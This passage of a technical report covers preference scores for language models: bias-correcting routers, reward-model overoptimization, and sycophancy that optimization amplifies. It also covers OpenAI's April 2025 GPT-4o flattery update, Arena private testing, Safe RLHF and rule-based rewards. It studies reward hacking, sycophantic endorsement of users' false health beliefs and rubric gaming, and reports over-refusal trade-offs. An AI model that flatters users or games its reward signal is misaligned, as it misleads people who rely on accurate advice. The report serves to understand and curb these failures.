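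Scale AI applies a similar idea when it chooses which pairs of models to compare, favouring pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. If their results are equally variable, its formula makes a pair with 10 votes over 900 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 1,000. In practice the difference is smaller, because one of the two models has to be the one the user is already talking to.

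Showing two answers side by side, as Scale AI and Arena do, also means that nobody gets only the experimental one. But the operator pays for both answers, and the user must read both. BARP, the router by Wei and colleagues, explores during training but not in use, so it would need another source of exploration to detect that a neglected model had improved.

### Meta-Router: correcting votes with expert labels

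Exploration produces more feedback without making it less biased. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, proposed in September 2025 to correct a large set of cheap preference labels with a small set of expert ones. Each label says how much better the strong model's answer to a question was than the weak model's. For a question *q*, let ψ(*q*) be the average expert label and η(*q*) the average preference label. The bias is

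Δ(*q*) = ψ(*q*) − η(*q*)

If Δ were known, the operator could add it to every preference label. For example, if a question about a rash has a preference label of 1 in favour of the strong model, and Δ for such questions is −0.7, the corrected label is 0.3. The operator would then train the router on the corrected labels together with the expert ones. The router sends a question to the strong model if the predicted advantage exceeds *w*, the smallest improvement that justifies the extra cost.

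Most questions have only one kind of label. Medical trials have the same problem, since each patient gets either the drug or the placebo and nobody sees what the other would have done. Zhang and colleagues treat the method of evaluation as the treatment, with expert labelling as the drug and preference labelling as the placebo. Δ(*q*) is the average effect of the treatment on questions like *q*, which statisticians already know how to estimate.

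They use two existing estimators. The DR-learner (for "doubly robust") predicts both labels for every question, μ₁ from experts and μ₀ from preferences. It also estimates *p*, the probability that a question of this kind went to the experts. Its first estimate of the bias is μ₁ − μ₀, which it then adjusts using the label that the question actually received:

- for an expert label, it adds (label − μ₁) / *p*
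- for a preference label, it subtracts (label − μ₀) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose μ₁ is 0.2, μ₀ is 0.6, *p* is 0.1 and the expert's label is 0.3. The estimate changes from −0.4 to −0.4 + 0.1/0.1 = 0.6. Estimates from single questions vary widely, so the method fits a smooth function to the estimates for all questions. With enough data, the result is right if either the predicted labels or the values of *p* are right. The other estimator, the R-learner, subtracts the predictable part of each label and of who supplied it, then finds the Δ that best explains the remainder.

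The correction assumes that the expert labels are correct on average and that experts and voters cover the same kinds of questions. It also assumes that nothing except the question influences both who labels it and what the label is.

Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-Router on the two sets of HealthBench labels from GPT-5-mini, using the scores based on physicians' criteria in place of expert labels. They set aside 500 questions for testing, gave 100, 500 or 1,000 of the others an "expert" label, and gave the rest only a preference label. They repeated this with 200 random splits and measured how much each router improved on random routing that used the strong model equally often.

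Meta-Router did better than the ordinary routers, especially with only 100 expert labels. Routers trained on preference labels alone, or on both kinds mixed without correction, did little better than random routing. Mixing can help, as it did when a small set of exam questions with known answers improved RouteLLM's routers. On HealthBench, though, the larger set of preference labels seems to have outweighed the expert ones.

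Subtracting a single average bias from every preference label worked about as well as mixing the labels without correction. The bias must therefore vary from question to question, so an operator can't remove it by subtracting a constant such as 0.47 from every label. Meta-Router also kept its advantage when a cheaper judge, Grok 4 Fast, supplied the preference labels.

A smaller test used 676 questions on law and finance from PRBench, with 50 to 150 expert labels. The DR-learner again beat the ordinary routers, but the R-learner had no clear advantage. In the 2025 version of the paper, which used only HealthBench, the R-learner did best throughout. An operator should probably try both learners on questions that experts have already labelled.

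GPT-5-mini produced both kinds of label in all the main tests, so these tests show that the method can correct one automated judgment towards another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that direct validation by experts would be better, but cite HealthBench's finding that GPT-4.1, given the criteria, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. No ordinary users voted in these tests, and their votes may be biased in ways that a language model's verdicts aren't.

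The correction fails if experts and voters label different kinds of questions. If pharmacists label only questions about medicines, the data provide no way to estimate the bias on questions about sleep. If experts label very few questions of some kind, *p* is close to zero, and dividing by it means one unusual label can distort the estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding preference labels from areas the experts didn't cover, but leave this for future work. They believe that without expert labels from a new field, no current method can align a router with what experts in that field would want.

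The scale of the labels matters too. When Zhang and colleagues didn't rescale the expert labels to match the spread of the preference labels, Meta-Router did no better than a router trained on the expert labels alone.

The health service could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which questions go to a pharmacist. It would then know *p*, and the pharmacist's questions would cover the same topics as everyone else's. Labelling 500 comparisons at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. The service would still have to run both models on every question it used for training, because Meta-Router can only correct existing comparisons, not create them for a model the router never chose.

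## What happens when a preference score is optimized

A flawed preference score does little harm if the health service only uses it to describe answers. It does more harm when the service uses it to choose answers or train a model, because the top-ranked answers include a disproportionate number whose scores are too high.

Suppose a reward model overrates 1 in 100 of the strong model's answers so badly that they outscore every good answer. With one candidate, the parent sees such an answer 1% of the time. That rises to 15% with best-of-16 and 63% with best-of-100, although the votes and the reward model stay the same.

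Proxy gaming means raising the preference score, intentionally or not, without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Feedback bias puts an error into the score, and optimization selects the answers that benefit from the error. Feedback bias and proxy gaming can each occur without the other. A leaderboard that favours long answers is biased even if no developer has tuned a model to it. A reward model trained on perfectly accurate votes will still give some unfamiliar answers the wrong score, and best-of-N selection will favour the ones it scores too high.

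### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a setting with no feedback bias. Human votes were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against them, and scored the results with the large reward model. Since the large model's scores defined quality, any decline had to come from errors in the small ones.

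At first both scores rose. Beyond a certain point, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gain in quality with two formulas, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The constant *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* how strongly the reward model's errors count against it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With invented constants of 1 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the curve looks like this:

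| Candidates | *d* | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Generating 43 candidates takes nearly three times as much computation as generating 16 but barely improves the answers, and generating more than 43 makes them worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

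Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance from their starting models. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so an operator can't use one distance limit for both methods.

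Ordinary random error doesn't explain the fall in quality. If a score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both vary equally, quality keeps rising with the score, on average by half as much. A decline means the reward model's errors have some other pattern, such as getting larger among the highest-scoring answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

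*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. It describes four possible patterns as optimization increases: quality keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. Its main theorem is that any bounded measure of quality has at most one turning point, which seems too broad. Suppose the good answers are those between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the preference score, plus the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then shows a good answer 30% of the time with one candidate, 33% with two, 4% with ten and 63% with a thousand, so quality has two turning points. The theorem presumably holds only if quality varies more simply with the score. An operator should therefore test several values of N before assuming that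 a decline will continue.

What Gao and colleagues couldn't find was a clean formula for the effect of more votes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, *K* the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. With *p* at 0.001 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the ceiling is 3.3σ. Best-of-N reaches a divergence of 5.3 at about 545 candidates, and going beyond that can't raise the ceiling. With 10 million comparisons the ceiling is 4.5σ, so a hundred times as many votes raise it by only 37%.

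Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. As in the 2022 experiments, the labels came from the same model that defined quality. Votes that favour the wrong answer could make the results much worse than the formula predicts.

### When optimization increases sycophancy

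The man who doubles his blood-pressure tablets on stressful days gets some answers that endorse his habit and some that correct him. Shapira and colleagues work out the conditions under which optimizing a preference score makes the endorsing answers more common.

Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since training ideally reweights each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), the share of endorsing answers changes by

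Cov(*A*, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

with both terms calculated under the starting model. The denominator is always positive, so endorsement grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentially weighted reward. If *p* is the starting share of endorsing answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of exp(β × reward) for endorsing and correcting answers, the change equals

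*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀)

Suppose 20% of the strong model's answers endorse the man's habit, and that they all score 1 point higher than the correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the endorsing answer. With β at 1, *m*₁ is 2.72 and *m*₀ is 1, so the share of endorsing answers rises by 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34 = 0.205, roughly doubling to 40%. With β at 3, the share reaches 83%.

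The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If only 1% of its answers endorse the habit, training with β at 1 raises that share to 2.7%. A model that reliably gives the right answer therefore has some protection from biased votes, although training with β at 3 would still raise the share to 17%.

Under weak optimization, the outcome depends only on average rewards, but a few very high scores can decide it when optimization is strong. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 90% of the correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Endorsing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.2, and with β at 1 their share rises from 20% to 29%. With β at 3 it falls to 11%, because the highest-scoring corrections gain the most weight. In other cases, endorsing answers can lose share at a low β and gain it at a higher one, so a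 test at a low β doesn't guarantee safety at a higher one.

Best-of-N has a parallel condition. For each answer, let *U* be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. The change in endorsement is

*N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1))

so endorsement grows if it is overrepresented near the top of the ranking. If endorsing answers always outscore correcting ones, the service shows one whenever at least one of the candidates endorses the habit. Starting from 20%, that happens 59% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% of the time with sixteen.

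Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. A gap of 0.01 produces the same 97% if one group always scores higher than the other, while training on that gap with β at 1 would raise the share only from 20% to 20.2%. An operator using best-of-N therefore can't dismiss a bias just because it is small. In practice, the two groups' scores usually overlap, which weakens the effect.

### How raters create the gap

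Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between endorsing and correcting answers to the raters' votes. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting answer, they convert the probability that raters prefer the endorsing one to log-odds, log(probability / (1 − probability)). If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in average reward. Otherwise, endorsing answers still get the higher average reward as long as the raters' bias exceeds a margin that depends on the fitting error.

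Endorsement can win a majority of votes without creating the gap. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the endorsing answer there recommends something obviously dangerous. Endorsement wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average.

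Raters may prefer answers that endorse a user's mistake because endorsement sounds supportive, or because they share the mistake. If sharing the mistake matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. It would apply to nearly every thumbs-up in a chat service, including the health service's.

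To see how often the gap occurs, they took questions with known answers and added a user's doubt or mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" The reward models favoured correction on the remaining prompts, so optimization helps there.

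As the theory predicts, larger values of N in best-of-N sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts with a gap in favour of endorsement and less sycophantic on the others. The answers in this test and those used to measure the gap came from different language models, so the gap seems to be a property of the reward model and the prompt. Over the full set of prompts, the model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

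The 30% to 40% figure is a rough estimate. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or warmth. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief. The three reward models tested are also small. Commercial developers often use larger, private ones, which may do better, although the largest of the three had no clear advantage.

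### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

λ = (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

or zero if *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀. In the example of the blood-pressure tablets, λ is exactly 1, which cancels the gap. Among all the ways to stop the increase, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It only prevents an increase, though, so 20% of the answers would still endorse the habit.

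A separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so they also derive a single average one, which will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They haven't tested either version, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

The penalty needs a detector that recognizes when an answer endorses a false belief, and optimization can exploit the detector's mistakes too. Suppose the detector catches 90% of endorsing answers and the penalty ranks those below every correct one. The undetected ones are only 2% of all answers, but if they still outscore the rest, best-of-16 selects one 28% of the time. That is far better than the 97% without the penalty, but worse than the 20% that users would see with no selection.

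### Candidates from different models

The best-of-N formula assumes that candidates are drawn independently from one starting model. The same formula applies to a pool of models if the service picks a model at random for each candidate, because the pool then acts as the starting model.

Usually each model writes one answer. Suppose the fast model endorses the man's habit 40% of the time, the strong one 15% and the cautious one 5%, for an average of 20%. If their errors are independent and endorsing answers always score highest, the service shows an endorsement 52% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.95). With three answers from a single model that endorses the habit 20% of the time, it would show one 49% of the time. Under these assumptions, a mixed pool is never safer than a uniform one with the same average, because the worst model so often supplies the winning answer.

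Having three answers adds no risk if all three models endorse the habit on the same occasions. Differences in style can also outweigh the preference for agreement. If the reward model gives the strong model a bonus of 0.54 for its longer answers, an endorsement from the fast model wins only if it gains more than 0.54 for agreeing. The operator has to measure the gap across the whole pool, because a reward model that scores corrections higher among one model's answers may score endorsements higher when it compares answers from several.

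A router trained on votes that reward agreement can also increase sycophancy, by sending more requests to the model that agrees most.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and withdrew it days later. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

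The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

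A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 higher than an endorsement, while the thumbs signal scores the endorsement 1.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the endorsement's overall advantage is 2.5*w* − 1, which is positive when *w* exceeds 0.4. If β is 3 and 20% of answers are endorsements at the start, a *w* of 0.3 lowers that share to 11%, and a *w* of 0.5 raises it to 35%.

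OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old model. The users seemed to like the new one. But the thumbs ratings were also part of the reward in training, so this comparison wasn't an independent check. If training had taught the model to please people at the expense of accuracy, that would have looked like an improvement.

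Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they mostly discussed its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account of the episode, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

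By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user comparisons are favorable. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, invite some users to try models before release, and announce even subtle changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes changes to training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. These commitments address the right failure, but they aren't by themselves evidence that later models are less sycophantic.

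### Private testing on Arena

Developers can also optimize a ranking by choosing which of their models to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons of 243 models on Arena. Arena let developers test unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the score of the model they released. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

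Testing many variants and keeping the best applies best-of-N selection to models instead of answers. Even if 27 models were identical, some would score high by luck. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but their detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons and an 11-point lead means winning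 51.6%.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. As LMArena points out, the margins of error overlap, so chance can explain the difference. But a developer who is allowed to publish the higher score still gains from it. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

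Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that is luck, but not the part that comes from finding the variant Arena's visitors like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called optimizing for "millions of people's preferences" a positive thing. Whether that is right depends on how well votes track quality. Testing does some good if a variant wins because it is more accurate, but it rewards proxy gaming if the variant wins because it uses more lists.

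Access to Arena's data offers another advantage. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU's exam questions, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show how much better the model would do in human votes. It is still reasonable evidence that a model can improve on Arena's kind of question without gaining general knowledge.

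That data was unevenly distributed. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data. Their estimate of the share of open models, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's 40.9%, although LMArena accuses them of understating it. The 38.6% combines 29.7% for models that anyone can download and 8.9% for fully open-source ones.

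Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets every developer test several private variants. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena publishes a list of retired models and adjusts its scores for unequal sampling, but still shows new and leading models more often. It also still shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased models it tests. The changes address scores that are high by chance, but developers can still tune models to Arena's voters.

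For a router trained on Arena votes, lucky scores probably matter least. In RouteLLM, 11 extra points would affect only a model near the boundary between tiers. Tuning to Arena's voters could do more damage, because the router would learn to prefer a model for requests on which that model has only learned to please those voters. Unequal sampling adds uncertainty, because a model with a tenth as many votes as another has a margin of error about three times as large, and adjusting the scores doesn't supply the missing votes. The health service can check for these problems by comparing the router's choices with expert ratings of answers to its own users' questions.

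### Which remedies work

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with such a penalty stayed stable where a method without a reference model was fragile, but that its strength still needed careful tuning. The penalty doesn't correct a biased score. If endorsing answers score 1 higher, even a β of 0.5 raises their share from 20% to 29%.

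For best-of-N, the corresponding remedy is to use fewer candidates or follow the preference score less strictly when choosing among them. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting that gives the highest quality. In their experiments, it gave better results than ordinary best-of-N with little extra computation. It needs examples with both a preference score and a measure of true quality, so the health service would have to pay pharmacists to grade a sample.

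Using several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends using several to estimate how uncertain a score is. If three reward models each overrate a different 1% of answers, taking the lowest of the three scores removes nearly all of those errors. But if the models learned from votes with the same bias, they will tend to share it. Shapira and colleagues tested three reward models with quite different designs, and all three favoured endorsement on a similar share of prompts. The models may have erred on different prompts, but the result gives little reason to expect that using several would cure sycophancy.

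Rewarding verified answers addresses the cause more directly. If the reward depends on whether a calculation is right or a program passes its tests, a model gets no reward for agreeing with a user's mistake, provided the check is correct. This works only for answers that can be checked. The health service can compare a dose with the official product information, but it has no such source for how to reassure a worried parent.

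Written scoring criteria, or rubrics, can assess such questions in more depth. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench seemed to make a language model's judgments fairer, but that test used them only to grade finished answers. A model trained against a rubric may learn to mention every item on it without giving sound advice, so an operator should keep some criteria out of training and use them only for testing.

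Fresh human votes help with new models and new kinds of answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining reward models on updated feedback slowed over-optimization, but by less each time. The formula from Aouad and colleagues also implies diminishing returns. Fresh votes from the same users would show the same preference for agreement, so the choice of voters matters more than the number of votes. The health service could have people who didn't ask the question rate the answers, or pay experts to do so.

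The best-supported way to limit sycophancy is probably to combine verified answers where they exist, an agreement penalty where a detector works well enough, and moderate optimization everywhere. The service also needs a measure of quality that it never uses for training or selection, such as pharmacists' monthly ratings of a random sample of answers. If the preference score rises while those ratings fall, the service has passed the peak of the curve and should reduce the number of candidates or restore an earlier model.

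## Combining fixed limits with preference scores

The health service now has a policy, a guard model and a preference score, but it still has to decide what to do when the answer people would like best might break a rule.

A filter removes every candidate whose estimated probability of breaking the policy is above a cutoff, then ranks the rest by preference score. A penalty keeps all the candidates but lowers the scores of the risky ones:

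adjusted score = preference score − λ × violation probability

where λ is the weight the operator puts on a violation. Constrained optimization considers many answers together. It maximizes their average preference score on condition that the average violation rate stays under a cap.

### One request under different settings

Suppose three candidates have these scores and violation probabilities:

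| Candidate | Preference score | Violation probability | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 | Adjusted, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first candidate wins if the penalty weight is below about 0.71, the second if it is between about 0.71 and 10.5, and the third if it is higher. A filter with a cutoff of 0.05 selects the second candidate, and one with a cutoff of 0.01 selects the third.

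A filter can reject every candidate and leave the service with nothing to show. A penalty always picks one, so it would send the parent a reply even if all three candidates were more likely than not to state a dose. The penalty's choice also depends on the scale of the scores. If the operator retrains the reward model and every score doubles, a weight of 1 picks the first candidate again (1.50 against 1.38) even though the policy hasn't changed, while the filter's choice stays the same.

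A cap on the average is looser than a cutoff at the same number. With a cap of 0.05, the service could show the first candidate on 10.7% of such requests and the second on the rest, for an average violation rate of 5%. The parent who gets the first candidate still faces a 30% risk. The permitted violations can also all fall on one topic. If a tenth of all requests are dose questions and no other answers break the rule, a cap of 1% allows one in ten dose answers to break it.

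### Safe RLHF

Developers mostly use the cap in training. In the best-known version, *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about becoming a serial killer, a detailed reply would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness.

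The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels trained a cost model, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The labels set a fixed zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores normally lack. An answer with a cost of 0 has a 50% probability of being harmful, and one with a cost of 2 has a probability of about 88%.

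Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer, with no cost allowed above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer a model might write, so they capped the average cost instead. Training then maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost − cap)

and adjusts λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, as it goes. If the average cost is over the cap, λ rises and harm counts for more. If it is under, λ falls.

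The three candidates can illustrate this, using violation probability instead of cost, a cap of 0.05, and a simplified rule that adds the violation probability minus the cap to λ at each step. When λ is 0.5, the first candidate wins. Its violation probability is 0.25 over the cap, so λ rises to 0.75. The second candidate then wins and is 0.03 under the cap, so λ falls to 0.72 and then to 0.69, where the first candidate wins again. Each rise takes about eight falls to undo, so over time the first candidate wins roughly 11% of the time, which is as often as the cap allows.

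After three rounds of this training, the share of answers that humans labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a test set that included many risky prompts. Human raters also found the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared one round of this training with training that used fixed weights, testing seven between 0.01 and 100. The high and low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones (1 and 2) did worse than the moving multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, is now very old and had little safety training, so a current model would have less room to improve.

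Averaging costs can also let very harmless answers offset harmful ones. Three answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.25, which satisfies a cap of zero even though one of the four answers is almost certainly harmful.

A successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the cap, and adds a statistical one. Suppose the cap is 1% and a test of 1,000 answers finds 8 violations. The measured rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. To be 95% confident of meeting the cap, the developer could accept at most 4 violations. The guarantee still applies to the average rather than to each answer, and it depends on how accurately violations are measured.

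An operator who can't retrain its models may be more interested in LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). LARA doesn't change the model's parameters, and instead balances reward against cost as the model generates text. This probably requires more access to the model than an ordinary rental service provides.

### Rule-based rewards

Safe RLHF learns what counts as harm from labelled examples, so changing the rules means relabelling, and the model can pick up labellers' mistakes. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people outside the US. Their method, developed at OpenAI, makes written rules part of the reward.

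They break a policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. The total reward is

reward model's score + *w*₁ × φ₁ + *w*₂ × φ₂ + …

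where each φ is mostly one of those probabilities, or the probability that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal". To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write good and bad answers to each prompt, and adjusted the weights until the better answer in each pair scored at least 1 higher wherever possible.

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that states the child's dose and 1.2 to one that refers the parent to the leaflet. The grader estimates the probability that each answer states a dose as 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. Giving this probability a weight of −2 brings the totals to 0.1 and 1.1, so the leaflet answer scores higher. But if another answer with a reward of 2.0 expresses the dose indirectly, such as "half of the small spoon", the grader may estimate the probability as only 0.3. Its total is then 1.4, and training rewards it above the leaflet answer, because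 the written rule is now applied as a penalty that depends on the grader's accuracy.

The smallest grader model judged 43.8% of the statements correctly and the largest 93.6%, on the same examples the researchers had used to tune the grading instructions. Models trained with weaker graders refused more of the requests they should have answered.

Researchers on the team, who couldn't see which model had written which answer, compared three versions of a large model:

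| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Allowed requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance if both errors count equally, which they don't for every operator. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the model with rule-based rewards produced forbidden content about 4% of the time, and the model with human safety labels did so 0.2% of the time. The health service would therefore still need its output check.

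### A filter is also an imperfect measure

A filter blocks only what the guard model judges to be a violation, so it does not enforce the policy as a fixed limit. Suppose each candidate has a 0.1% chance of containing a violation that the guard model misses, and that such answers score highest because they give people the dose they asked for. With one candidate per request, the service shows a violation in 0.1% of requests. With 100 candidates, it shows one in about 9.5% of requests (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), even though the policy, the cutoff and the guard model are the same.

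The service could keep the rate under 1% by generating at most 10 candidates. A second guard model that catches 90% of what the first one misses would cut the rate at 100 candidates to about 1%, if its mistakes are independent of the first model's. It would help much less if both models overlook doses given in spoonfuls.

### Who should set the numbers

The number of candidates is therefore a safety setting, like the cutoff, the cap and the penalty weight. Raising it from 10 to 100 to improve users' ratings also loosens the limit.

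The penalty weight is the hardest of these numbers to set because few people can tell what it means. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a weight of 1 makes an answer that is certain to violate the policy acceptable whenever more than 73% of people would prefer it to a safe answer. Few pharmacists would approve that rule, though they might accept it if it were written as "λ = 1". It is better to ask a pharmacist how many dose answers in a thousand the system may let through, and have engineers calculate the weight from her reply.

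The operator should make the final decision because it is accountable for the harm, and it should take advice from people who know the subject and people the errors would affect. User votes shouldn't change the number, for the same reason that they shouldn't remove the rule. The model's provider can set outer bounds, as Zhang and colleagues propose for CoSA.

The technical papers mostly leave open who sets the limits and how. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cap "a user-specified safety threshold", and the "user" is presumably whoever runs the training. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated on the policy. Their experiments show that a technical choice can also affect the result. Changing the ratio of requests to refuse to requests to answer in the training data traded safety against over-refusal, much as changing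 a penalty weight would.

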